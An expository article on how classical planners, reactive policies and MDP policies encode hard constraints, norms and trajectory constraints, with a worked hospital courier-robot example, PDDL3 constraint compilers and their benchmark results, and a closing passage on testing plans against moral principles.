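# How classical and policy-based planners handle constraints on agent behaviour

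## Plans, policies and the rules an agent must keep

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a mobile robot or a software system, can choose actions to reach a goal. The field grew out of an effort around 1966 to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. A classical planner returns a *plan*, a fixed sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. Other planners return a *policy*, a function that gives the next action for each state the agent may be in, or for each history of states.

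People who build such agents nearly always want them to do more than reach a goal. A hospital robot should deliver medicine without entering certain rooms, and if it does enter one, someone should be told. Where a designer can specify such requirements, and what happens when the agent cannot meet them, depends on the kind of planner.

### The classical planning problem

The standard notation descends from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a 1971 planner that controlled the robot Shakey as it moved between rooms and pushed objects about. In its simplified modern form, which Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, set out for students, a classical planning problem is a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩:

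- F is a set of facts, each of them true or false, such as "the door is locked".
- O is a set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must hold beforehand, an add list add(a) of facts that it makes true, and a delete list del(a) of facts that it makes false.
- I is the initial state.
- G is the goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end.

A state is the set of facts true at one moment, and every fact outside the set counts as false. An action is applicable in state s when s contains all its preconditions, and it produces the new state

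```
s' = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
```

that is, s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each is applicable when its turn comes and after which every fact in G holds. Where some plans are better than others, a designer can give each action a cost c(a), as *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) does, and the cost of a plan is then the sum over its actions.

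The goal G usually specifies only a few facts about the final state, and it places no conditions on the intermediate states.

Designers mostly write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes the two parts of a PDDL description. The domain contains the predicates and actions, and the problem contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain can be used for many problems, so a ban built into the domain's actions applies to every task in that domain, while a condition added to the goal applies only to that task.

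To find a plan, the simplest method is to try actions and see where they lead. Aiello and Georgievski work through a small case in which a person stands inside a locked home without the keys and wants to be outside with them. Three true-or-false facts describe the situation, so there are eight possible states. Forward search starts from the initial state, lists the applicable actions and grows a branch for each:

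```
inside, no keys, locked
└─ get keys → inside, keys, locked
   ├─ open door → inside, keys, open
   │  ├─ leave → outside, keys, open        (goal)
   │  ├─ drop keys → inside, no keys, open
   │  └─ lock door → inside, keys, locked   (repeat)
   └─ drop keys → inside, no keys, locked   (repeat)
```

Each path from the root is a sequence of actions, and the node at its end is the resulting state. *Get keys, open door, leave* reaches the goal, so the search can stop there. Two other branches lead back to states already in the tree. A program that always tried *drop keys* first would pick the keys up and put them down forever, so a practical planner records the states it has visited. If b actions are applicable in every state, there are b^d sequences of length d, so planners don't build the whole tree for sizeable problems.

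Forward search also spends effort on irrelevant actions. If the person can pick up any of ten keys but only one matters, there are still ten pick-up actions to try. Backward search avoids this by starting from the goal and considering only actions that add some part of it. It then replaces that part with whatever must have held just before the action. However, each node then stands for a set of states instead of a single state. Good heuristics (estimates of the remaining distance, which steer the search) are hard to design for sets, and Aiello and Georgievski give this as the main reason planners more often search forwards.

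Classical planning assumes that there are finitely many states and that the planner knows the initial one completely. It also assumes that each action has exactly one outcome, that only the agent's actions change the world, and that time is represented only by the order of the steps. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, conclude that such an agent needs no sensors while it acts. It can predict the exact result of any sequence of actions, so a "straight-line plan", carried out without observation, is as good as any plan that depends on information gathered on the way. Textbooks describe classical planning as fully observable, while Boutilier and colleagues describe it as non-observable. The two descriptions are compatible because an agent that can compute the current state does not need to observe it.

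### Policies as rules for reacting

Most of these assumptions fail in a corridor with people in it. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) used the word *reactive* only for systems that respond to changes in their environment as they go, which excludes a robot that follows a plan without checking that its operations have worked. She accepted blind execution only for simple tasks in carefully engineered domains.

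The plainest policy for a reactive agent is a list of if-then rules. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, puts the rules in order of priority. The agent scans the list from the top, performs the action of the first rule whose condition holds, and goes on checking all the conditions while it acts. His program for driving a robot to a given location has three rules:

1. If the robot is at the location, do nothing.
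2. If the robot is heading straight for the location, move forward.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

If somebody bumps the robot off its heading while it is moving forward, the second condition fails and the robot rotates until that condition holds again. The programmer did not have to foresee the bump. A shove that lands the robot on its target also does no harm, because the first rule then applies.

Programmers write such a list backwards from the goal. The first condition is the goal itself, and the action in each later rule should normally bring about the condition of some rule higher up. Nilsson calls a list *universal* if it has this property and at least one of its conditions holds in every possible situation. A universal list always achieves its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors. It still does so with occasional errors as long as the actions "usually" have their normal effects,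 though Nilsson does not define "usually" more precisely.

Nilsson compares these lists to the universal plans in Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987). Each universal plan compactly represents every classical plan, and the environment's behaviour during execution determines which part the agent carries out. Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as a function from states to actions. They call the plan sound if it returns only actions that the agent can execute in the current state and reports success exactly when the goal holds. Their version also has a special output for states that the plan cannot handle, for instance because no route to the goal remains. With n facts there are 2^n states, and Schoppers and the critic Matthew Ginsberg argued at length over whether such a function could fit in any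 reasonable memory.

### Policies as solutions of a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts numbers where Nilsson has "usually". In the definition that Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, use, an MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S and A are finite sets of states and actions. T(s, a, s') is the probability that action a, performed in state s, leads to state s', and R(s, a) is the immediate reward for performing a in s. A policy π assigns an action to every state. The solution is the policy with the highest expected total reward, and one finds it through an equation for the best total V(s) that the agent can expect from state s onwards:

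```
V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s') · V(s') ]
```

The sum runs over all possible next states s'. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite when the process never ends. The best action in s is the one that attains the maximum. A planner that has T and R can compute the values and best actions before the agent moves. An agent without T and R has to estimate the values by acting and observing rewards, which is reinforcement learning.

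Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the model with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. In one version, the robot earns 10 at each stage when no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and it loses 1 for every action except staying still. In one six-stage run, mail arrives and the robot picks it up, carries it two moves to the office and hands it over. The robot earns the reward only at the first and last stages, for a total of 20, or 16 after subtracting 1 for each of its four actions. The description includes no goal, and delivering the mail is worthwhile only because the robot forfeits 10 at each stage when mail is undelivered.

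The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If the past matters, the modeller can include it in the state, though this increases the number of states. They accordingly define a policy in the most general way, as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to its next action. If the agent sees the full state, the Markov assumption holds, and rewards add up stage by stage, then the agent can ignore the history without loss and choose its action from the current state and stage alone. An agent that observes nothing can use only the current stage and its own past actions, so its policy reduces to a plan, a fixed sequence of actions.

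A plan is a very restricted policy, and a classical problem is a very restricted MDP. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) describes the state model behind a STRIPS problem as a deterministic MDP. These restrictions allow an agent to carry out a plan without observing the state after each action.

| | Classical plan | Reactive rules | MDP policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of an action | One certain outcome | Normally the intended one | Several outcomes with known probabilities |
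| Observation while acting | None needed | The conditions in the rules, continuously | The current state, completely |
| Changes the agent did not cause | None | Possible, if not too frequent | Part of the transition probabilities |
| Standard of success | Goal reached or not | Goal reached eventually | Highest expected total reward |

### Goals, constraints and norms

A *goal* is a condition for the agent to bring about. In a classical problem, it applies only to the final state. A *hard constraint* is a requirement that every accepted plan or policy must meet. A *soft constraint* is a requirement that the agent may break, but with a stated penalty. Either kind of constraint may be a *trajectory constraint*, which applies to the whole sequence of states, for example by requiring that a condition never holds or that it holds after another.

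Hard constraints are easy to confuse with preconditions. In the example above, having the keys is a precondition for opening the door because the action cannot succeed without them. A ban on opening the door forbids an action the agent is able to perform. Boutilier and colleagues regard preconditions as mostly a computational convenience, since an MDP can let the agent attempt any action in any state and represent failure in the transition probabilities. Many designers encode a ban as another precondition, but the planner then cannot distinguish forbidden actions from impossible ones.

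A *norm* is an obligation, prohibition or permission that applies to an agent under stated conditions. Norms may be legal, social or ethical; *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives traffic law, queuing and fairness in automated decisions as examples. Deontic logic, which formalises norms, usually takes obligation as basic and defines prohibition and permission in terms of it. In the traditional scheme, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), p is impermissible when its negation is obligatory (O ¬p) and permissible when its negation is not obligatory (¬O ¬p), where O p means "it is obligatory that p". For example, someone who has borrowed a friend's car until noon is obliged to return it by then, which is the same as being prohibited from keeping it longer, and is permitted to return it with a full battery.

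A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that arises only when another norm has been broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives library fines as one example. Readers ought to return their books by the due date, and if they do not, they must pay a fine. A reader who pays the fine has still broken the duty to return the books on time.

That example also shows how a norm differs from a hard constraint: what is obligatory, unlike what is necessary, often doesn't happen. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, a survey of deontic logic and its uses in computing, call the possibility of violation a fundamental characteristic of norms. They give the example of a library database, which ought to satisfy the constraint that books are returned within three weeks. If the software rejected every entry that broke this constraint, the librarian could not record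 overdue books, which are the ones that need recording. They also say that physical enforcement suits many rules on access to computer systems, but where users resist being forced into a rigid pattern, the main concern becomes detecting undesired behaviour, and the rules work better as norms.

Detecting a breach requires a definition of one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* counts an obligation to see to p under condition q as violated when the agent's knowledge base entails q and does not entail p. A prohibition of p is violated when the knowledge base entails p. The traditional scheme treats an obligation to see to p and a prohibition of ¬p as the same norm. These definitions fit that scheme in a classical state, where every fact is either true or false, but not when the agent's knowledge has gaps. An agent that can establish neither p nor ¬p has violated the obligation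 but not the prohibition. Whether a robot with imperfect sensors is recorded as breaching a norm can therefore depend on whether the norm is worded as an obligation or a prohibition.

The relation between norms and soft constraints is less settled. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) in effect treats norms as soft constraints. It gives every norm a positive whole-number weight, and the agent chooses the decision that minimises the total weight of its violations. One example combines an obligation to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches with a prohibition on moving right when a cyclist is present. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) comes closer to hard constraints. It treats norms as guard rails, so a plan begins with a check on what a relevant agent believes to be permissible. To make this check, it reduces obligations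 to permissions, which loses their power to require action. A duty to pay a fine, for example, becomes only a permission to pay it.

### The courier robot

One small example is enough to compare the encodings. A courier robot in a hospital has to take medicine from the pharmacy P to a patient's room R. The short route, P–W–R, takes two moves and goes through a ward W where patients are asleep. The detour, P–A–B–C–R, takes four moves and goes through corridor stretches A, B and C. The robot must follow two rules.

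- Rule 1: never enter W.
- Rule 2: if you have entered W, notify the nurse.

Rule 1 is a prohibition. Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies when the agent has broken Rule 1. Notifying the nurse takes one action and does not undo the entry.

As a classical problem, the example needs one fact for each location, such as at(P), and one more fact, notified. The initial state is {at(P)} and the goal is {at(R)}. The robot moves along each link only toward R, and it can send the notice from the ward or the room.

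| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(x, y), for the links P–W, W–R, P–A, A–B, B–C and C–R | at(x) | at(y) | at(x) |
| notify(x), for x = W or R | at(x) | notified | nothing |
| wait | at(P) | nothing | nothing |

In the certain version, every move ends where it should. In the uncertain version, the move from A to B ends in B with probability 0.9 and in W with probability 0.1, while all other actions remain certain. Under both rules, a robot that lands in W by accident has entered W.

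The uncertain version is an MDP whose rewards are not yet specified, because encodings differ on, among other things, how much to penalise entering the ward. The classical version is complete, but it includes neither rule. A robot that reaches R without having sent a notice is in the state {at(R)}, whether it went through the ward or around it.

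## Hard constraints in a classical planner

Without any rules, a planner that looks for the shortest plan returns *move(P, W), move(W, R)*, which sends the courier through the ward. To prevent this without altering the planner, a designer can change the set of actions, their preconditions or the goal.

### Banning actions and extending the goal

The designer can enforce Rule 1 by deleting move(P, W). In the certain version of the problem, no other action leads into the ward, so every remaining plan takes the detour. But this encoding removes only one action, while Rule 1 applies to the ward however it is entered. If the hospital later builds a lift that opens into the ward and somebody adds an action for riding it, the ban won't cover the lift until somebody deletes that action too.

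A PDDL domain normally contains a single *action schema*, move(x, y), where x and y can be any two linked places. There is no separate move(P, W) to delete, so the designer bars entry to W by adding the precondition y ≠ W. Preconditions can also depend on the current state. If the robot had to stay out of the ward only while patients sleep, the precondition for entering W would be that asleep(W) is false, and the robot could take the short route at noon if they were awake.

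The goal is less useful for enforcing these constraints. Adding ¬at(W), "the robot is not in W", doesn't affect the route, because a robot in the patient's room is outside the ward however it got there. Adding notified to enforce Rule 2 would require a robot that took the detour to report an entry that never happened. Both additions fail because the final state doesn't record the route.

### Safe plans and tidy plans

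Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed that a planner accept two kinds of standing condition in addition to its goal. They had in mind agents such as a software assistant that, when told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. They considered giving the agent a utility function over states of the world, but this turns planning into optimisation, and in the worst case the agent has to examine every plan. They also considered engineering a reactive agent to behave safely. The engineer would have to repeat this work for each goal and for each user with a different notion of harm, whereas a condition written for a planner applies to every later goal.

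The condition *dont-disturb(C)* forbids the agent to make C false at any point. The condition *restore(C)* lets the agent make C false for a while, as long as C is true again at the end. C may contain variables, and the definitions apply to each instance of C separately:

```
dont-disturb(C):  if C holds in the initial state,
                  then C holds after every action

restore(C):       if C holds in the initial state,
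                  then C holds in the final state,
                  unless the goal entails that C is false
```

For example, dont-disturb(on-tape(f) ∨ file(f)) allows the agent to delete a file only if there is a copy on tape.

The planner checks dont-disturb conditions whenever it considers a new action. It compares each effect of the action with each condition and works out when the effect would break the condition. Deleting *paper.tex* breaks the condition on files exactly when *paper.tex* is not on tape. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses:

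- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true in the initial state, the action does no new harm and the planner may add it.
- *Confront*: if the effect occurs only under some condition S, the planner takes on the subgoal of making S false at the time of the action.
- *Evade*: the planner adds steps that keep the violation from arising, here by copying the file to tape first.
- *Refuse*: the planner gives up the action and looks for another way to its goal.

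Disavowing does not work for *paper.tex* because the file exists at the start, and confronting does not work because deletion removes the file unconditionally. The planner has to archive the file or leave it alone. The check takes little computation, proportional to the number of effects times the length of the condition. Its influence on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer branches to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never halt.

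A dont-disturb condition takes priority over the goal. An agent ordered to free disk space should not do so if the only way is to destroy valuable files. A restore condition gives way to the goal, so the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds clean-up goals for any restore conditions that plan violates. The planner abandons any clean-up goal it cannot achieve and tries the next. It never revises the original plan, so it may leave violations that a different plan would have avoided. This did not happen in the cases that Weld and Etzioni investigated, partly because most actions in kitchens and file systems are easy to reverse.

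For the courier, dont-disturb(¬at(W)) expresses Rule 1, but restore(¬at(W)) does not express Rule 2, because the robot can satisfy it just by leaving the ward. To express Rule 2, the designer must add a fact *entered*, which every move into W makes true and no action makes false, and then write restore(¬entered ∨ notified). This formula is true at the start, false once the robot has entered the ward, and true again after the notice.

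### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

The fifth International Planning Competition, in 2006, adopted a version of PDDL in which designers can state conditions on the whole run of states. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, set out its syntax and meaning. PDDL3 has operators for deadlines, such as requiring a condition within ten steps, and five operators that involve only order:

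| Constraint | Holds for a run of states when | Example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | always ¬at(W): never be in the ward |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | sometime at(B): pass through B |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch of states | at-most-once at(P): never come back to the pharmacy |
| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in a strictly earlier state | sometime-before at(R) at(C): reach the room only after C |
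| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true in the same state or a later one | sometime-after at(W) notified: report any entry |

The courier's two rules take three lines:

```
(:constraints (and
   (always (not (at W)))
   (sometime-after (at W) (notified))))
```

Designers can put constraints in the problem file or in the domain file. Gerevini and Long allow them in the domain file because some are safety conditions, legal requirements or operating procedures, which every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limits. Writing these rules in the constraints field, rather than as preconditions by hand, keeps them visibly separate from physical limits.

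An always constraint is slightly stricter than dont-disturb. Suppose the robot's charging dock is in the ward, so the robot is in W when it receives its order. Under always ¬at(W) the problem has no solution, because the initial state already violates the constraint. Weld and Etzioni count only new violations, so under dont-disturb(¬at(W)) the robot may leave and make its delivery. Under their formal definition it may even go back in, because the condition did not hold at the start. Their looser wording, that no action may make the condition false, would forbid the return. An advantage of dont-disturb conditions is that they never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Always constraints can contradict each other, and when they may use full first-order formulas, no algorithm can always determine whether they do.

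Krzisch and Meneguzzi, in *Planning in a Normative System*, use the PDDL3 operators to express norms, some with penalties, but they describe at-most-once φ more strictly than PDDL3 does, as φ being true in at most *one state*. They also treat a plan in which φ is true in two intermediate states as beyond repair. Under Gerevini and Long's definition, those two states do not violate the constraint if they are adjacent. For example, a courier that waits once at the pharmacy, P, before leaving spends two consecutive states there, which satisfies at-most-once at(P) in PDDL3 but violates it on the one-state reading. Gerevini and Long give the example that the robot should pick up each block at most once, which they write as at-most-once holding(b). On the one-state reading, the robot would also have to put the block down with its next action.

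PDDL3 constraints can refer to states but not to actions, such as notifying the nurse. The courier problem therefore uses the fact notified, which the action makes true. In a larger building, however, a robot could report its first visit to the ward, enter again later, and satisfy sometime-after without a second report, because no action deletes notified. The designer can fix this by making every move into the ward delete notified. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, extended the language with constraints on actions, and *Polyscene* (2026), which uses a planner to generate scenarios, combines constraints on states and actions. Gerevini and Long also left nesting out of PDDL3, so a designer cannot put one operator inside another to say that after entering the ward the robot must stay there until it has notified the nurse.

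Robotics researchers still use the PDDL3 notation for hard safety rules. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gives the example of never placing a block on top of a fragile one, which was also one of Gerevini and Long's examples twenty years earlier. Writing the rule correctly is a separate difficulty, and a planner will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints in English to common planning benchmarks and gave them to four reasoning models, which either wrote the plan directly or translated the problem into a formal language for a planner to solve. The added sentence consistently halved the models' performance.

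### Compiling constraints away

The simplest way to use trajectory constraints is to check them at the end. In *SLoSa* (2026), which trains a compact language model to write robot plans, a verifier evaluates the constraints once it has a complete executable run. This detects bad plans without guiding the search for good ones. Other planners use the constraints during the search. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a planner called TempLM could turn each constraint into time intervals in which a fact must hold. If a pallet must always be clear, TempLM discards any partial plan in which an action puts something on it.

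Another option is to use a *compiler*, which turns a problem with constraints into an ordinary classical problem with the same solutions. Any planner that supports the new problem's language features can then solve it. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) describes one such compiler, TCORE.

One of them is *regression*. The regression R(φ, a) is the weakest condition before action a that makes φ true after it. In other words, φ holds after a exactly when R(φ, a) holds before a. To compute it, the compiler replaces every fact f in φ with

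```
Γ(f, a) ∨ ( f ∧ ¬Γ(¬f, a) )
```

where Γ(f, a) is the condition under which a makes f true and Γ(¬f, a) the condition under which a makes f false. The formula means that f is true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if f was true already and the action leaves it alone. For plain STRIPS actions this reduces to three cases. A fact on the add list becomes "true", a fact on the delete list becomes "false", and any other fact stays as it is.

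TCORE's other device is the *monitor atom*, an extra true-or-false fact that records how a constraint has fared so far. An atom *seen* records that some formula has been true at least once, and an atom *hold* records that a constraint is satisfied at present. The compiler then changes every action a as follows:

| Constraint | Monitor atom | Change to action a |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | none | a has the extra precondition R(φ, a) |
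| at-most-once φ | seen φ | a is inapplicable if φ has been true before, is false now and would become true again |
| sometime-before φ ψ | seen ψ | a is inapplicable if φ would be true after it and ψ has not yet been true |
| sometime φ | hold | a switches *hold* on if φ will be true after it |
| sometime-after φ ψ | hold | a switches *hold* off if φ will be true and ψ false after it, and on if ψ will be true |

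No later action can undo a violation of *always*, *at-most-once* or *sometime-before*, so the compiler blocks any action that would cause one, and the planner never extends a plan that has already failed. A plan that does not yet satisfy *sometime* or *sometime-after* may still do so later, so for these constraints the compiler adds the *hold* atom to the goal.

### The two courier rules after compilation

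Rule 1 is always ¬at(W). Regressing ¬at(W) through three of the courier's moves gives

```
R(¬at(W), move(P, W)) = false       the move adds at(W)
R(¬at(W), move(W, R)) = true        the move deletes at(W)
R(¬at(W), move(P, A)) = ¬at(W)      the move does not affect at(W)
```

The move from P to W now has a precondition that can never hold, which amounts to deleting it. Where regression returns the formula unchanged, as for the move from P to A, the compiler can leave the action as it was. If the compiler works on the schema move(x, y), it adds the precondition

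```
y ≠ W  ∧  ( ¬at(W) ∨ x = W )
```

The part in brackets is always true for a robot that can be in only one place, since a robot in W can only move from W. This leaves y ≠ W, the precondition that the designer wrote by hand earlier. The compiler instead derives the precondition from the effects of each action, so it also blocks the new lift.

Rule 2 is sometime-after at(W) notified. The robot starts outside the ward with nothing to report, so the atom *hold* is true in the initial state. The move from P to W switches it off, unless notified is already true. Both versions of notify switch it on. No other action affects it, and the new goal is {at(R), hold}. With Rule 1 left out for the moment, the short route looks like this:

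```
action         location and notice      hold
(start)        at(P)                    true
move(P, W)     at(W)                    false
move(W, R)     at(R)                    false     goal not reached
notify(R)      at(R), notified          true      goal reached
```

The detour and an unreported trip through the ward now end in different states, and of the two only the detour satisfies the goal.

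The shortest plan depends on which rules the designer includes:

| Rules in the problem | Shortest plan | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Through the ward | 2 |
| Rule 2 only | Through the ward, with a notice | 3 |
| Rule 1 only | Detour | 4 |
| Both rules | Detour | 4 |
| Rule 1, with notified added to the goal | Detour, with a needless notice | 5 |

Under Rule 2 alone, the planner ranks walking past the sleeping patients and reporting it above going around. Under both rules, every plan the planner accepts avoids the ward, so *hold* never changes. Rule 2 then has no effect, because its duty arises only after a breach.

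Compilation also has a drawback for the designer, because it turns Rule 1 back into a precondition. If the planner finds no solution, the designer can't tell from the compiled problem whether a locked door or a rule is in the way, and has to run the planner again without the constraints to find out.

A monitor can also keep a count, and *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a whole number d for accumulated danger, which hazardous actions raise. The goal requires only that the final value of d be at or below a limit. In the benchmark the limit is zero, so a single triggered danger makes a plan unsafe. The formalism also allows actions that reduce d, such as cleaning up a spill. A designer who let notify reduce d would therefore be treating a reported entry the same as no entry. That would be a reasonable way to encode Rule 2, but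 it would not enforce Rule 1.

### Grounded and lifted compilers

TCORE first *grounds* the problem, replacing every schema with one action for each combination of objects. The courier's schema becomes six moves. A schema with several variables produces a very large number of ground actions when the problem has many objects. For example, a schema for picking up a tower of two blocks has one ground action for every ordered pair of blocks.

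In the original tests, the benefits of grounding outweighed the added computation in most domains. Bonassi and colleagues took 416 problems from five domains of the 2006 competition. The competition problems had only soft preferences, so the researchers collected plans for them and turned the preferences each plan satisfied into hard constraints. With TCORE, the planner LAMA solved 311 problems. The best of five rival systems, a compiler that translates constraints into automata, led to 235 solutions, and the best planner with built-in support for constraints solved 228. In the travelling and purchasing domain, however, TCORE led to only 22 solutions and the automata compiler to 58, because TCORE did not finish grounding several of the problems.

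*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that avoid grounding. LiftedTCORE regresses formulas through schemas, as in the example with y ≠ W above. The Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC) adds the same preconditions and effects to every action instead of using regression, and it checks each state one step late. For Rule 1, it gives every action the precondition ¬at(W). The planner can then send the robot into the ward, but no action is applicable there, so the plan can't continue. A plan might also end in a state that breaks a constraint, with no next action to reveal the violation, so LCC adds a last action, *fin*, to check the final state.

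For the comparison, Mantenoglou and colleagues generated 280 problems from the seven domains of the 2023 competition. For each problem they computed an optimal plan without constraints, then looked for constraints that would rule out this plan without making the problem unsolvable. In a puzzle where robots slide until they hit something, the optimal plan took two pushes. Forbidding one robot to stand on one square raised the minimum to four. Half the problems had constraints about particular objects, and the other half had constraints with quantifiers, such as "no robot may ever stand on this square". LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each compiled problem.

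| | TCORE | LiftedTCORE | LCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compilation time, particular objects | 4.518 s | 0.023 s | 0.003 s |
| Average compilation time, quantifiers | 5.956 s | 0.081 s | 0.003 s |
| Average number of actions in the output | about 21,000 | 7 | 8 |
| Average number of effects, particular objects | about 95,000 | 58 | 63 |
| Problems solved, particular objects (of 140) | 132 | 133 | 133 |
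| Problems solved, quantifiers (of 140) | 113 | 105 | 113 |
| Problems solved in total (of 280) | 245 | 238 | 246 |

The lifted compilers are hundreds of times faster and their output is thousands of times smaller, yet LAMA solved almost the same number of problems with each. A difference of five seconds matters little when the limit is 30 minutes. LAMA also grounds whatever problem it receives, so lifted compilation only postpones the grounding. Planners that avoid grounding could benefit more, but they still have limited support for the complex preconditions and conditional effects that these compilers produce. For now, the clearest gain is that a person can read and debug a problem with seven actions, which is hardly possible with 21,000. With LTL-C, a lifted compiler that uses automata, LAMA solved 158 problems, but LTL-C could not process two of the seven domains. In the other five,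 LAMA solved 173 problems with TCORE, 173 with LCC and 165 with LiftedTCORE.

LCC's late check sometimes wastes a lot of search. In the quantum-circuit domain with quantified constraints, LAMA explored about 408,000 states on average after LCC and 224 after LiftedTCORE. In the labyrinth domain, LCC led to fewer explored states than LiftedTCORE. LAMA solved 234 problems with both compilers and planned faster after LiftedTCORE in 161 of them. LiftedTCORE's weakness is that it produces longer formulas. With quantified constraints, the longest formula in each problem had 26 atoms on average, compared with 18 for LCC.

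The ranking changes when there are many constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues also ran the compilers on the older benchmark, where a problem can have hundreds of constraints. In the three domains that all four compilers could process, TCORE led to 194 solutions, LTL-C to 137, LCC to 49 and LiftedTCORE to 39. A ground action such as move(P, W) affects few constraints, so TCORE adds little to each one. A lifted compiler has to give each action schema the conditions for every constraint that any of its instances might affect, and LAMA often ran out of memory before it began to search. A designer therefore has reason to prefer a lifted compiler when a problem has many objects and few constraints, but grounding the problem first is probably better when it has many constraints. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) reports that a newer compiler, which builds a small automaton for each constraint,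 takes time proportional to the number of constraints and remains competitive on published PDDL3 problems with up to 128 of them.

### Outcomes missing from the model

Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that their compilers are correct, meaning that a plan solves the compiled problem exactly when it solves the original problem and satisfies its constraints, apart from the extra *fin* in LCC's case. The proof covers only behaviour within the planner's model. In the uncertain version of the courier problem, the move from A to B lands the robot in the ward one time in ten, but a classical action has only one outcome. A designer would usually model the move as adding at(B) and deleting at(A). Regressing ¬at(W) through this action leaves it unchanged, so the compiler adds no precondition. The planner then returns the detour as a plan that satisfies both rules, but over a thousand deliveries the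 robot enters the ward about a hundred times.

Rule 2 fails along with Rule 1. In the planner's model, the robot is in B and the atom *hold* is still true, so the plan contains no notice to the nurse. The plan's next action is to move from B to C, which is not applicable in the ward. A robot that carries out the plan without observing its position tries the move anyway and does not notify the nurse.

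Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this limit. They adopted the standard assumptions of classical planning and said the most important open question was how to weaken two of them, that the world is static and that information is complete.

Suppose the designer adds the missing outcome to the model, so that the move from A to B has two possible outcomes, and requires Rule 1 to hold after each. Regression through the outcome that ends in W gives "false", so the compiler blocks this move, as it blocked the move from P to W. Both routes are now blocked, and the planner correctly reports that there is no plan for delivering the medicine.

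## Testing a whole plan against a moral principle

Constraints such as *always* and *sometime-after* apply to a single sequence of states, so a planner can check a plan against them without considering other plans. Many moral principles require comparing the plan with alternatives. Judging whether a robot brought about the best available outcome requires knowing which other outcomes it could have reached, and judging whether it caused a harm requires knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently.

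Moral principles usually apply to single actions. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, explain why testing each action as the planner adds it fails for utilitarianism, the principle that an agent should bring about the greatest total good. An action that temporarily lowers the total may be the only way to a much better final state. Suppose the courier's detour is closed, disturbing the ward counts as −1 and delivering the medicine counts as 5. The first move takes the total from 0 to −1, and the second takes it to 4. A robot that rejected every action that lowers the total would never deliver the medicine. Testing single actions can also be too lenient, because some do their harm later, as when pulling a railway lever hurts someone only once the train arrives.

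### Utilities, outside events and replays

Lindner and colleagues therefore evaluate finished plans. They start from a classical problem in which facts have the form variable = value, such as *lever = left*, and an action's effects may depend on the state. They add a utility function u, which gives a number to every fact and to every action of the agent. Negative numbers mean morally bad, zero means neutral and positive numbers mean good. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts. An action's utility need not match those of its effects, so a modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can give it a negative utility even where all its effects are good.

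Outside events can also cause changes. Each event has preconditions and a list of time steps. At each listed step, the event occurs right after the agent's action if its preconditions hold. If the plan ends before the last event is due, the evaluation continues with empty actions, which do nothing, so the plan is still judged on a crash that happens after it ends.

The evaluator determines what the agent caused by replaying the plan from the same initial state, with some actions replaced by the empty action or some effects deleted, and comparing the final states. A replay skips any action whose preconditions no longer hold. Otherwise, most replays would stop early, because later actions in a plan tend to depend on earlier ones.

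### Six tests

| Test | A plan passes if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions has negative utility |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher utility than its final state |
| Do-no-harm | every bad fact in its final state also holds after every replay that skips some of its actions |
| Asimovian | every bad fact in its final state also holds after every other course of action |
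| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no bad fact in its final state is a means to a goal |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm tests, its goal includes a good fact and no bad one, and its final state has positive utility |

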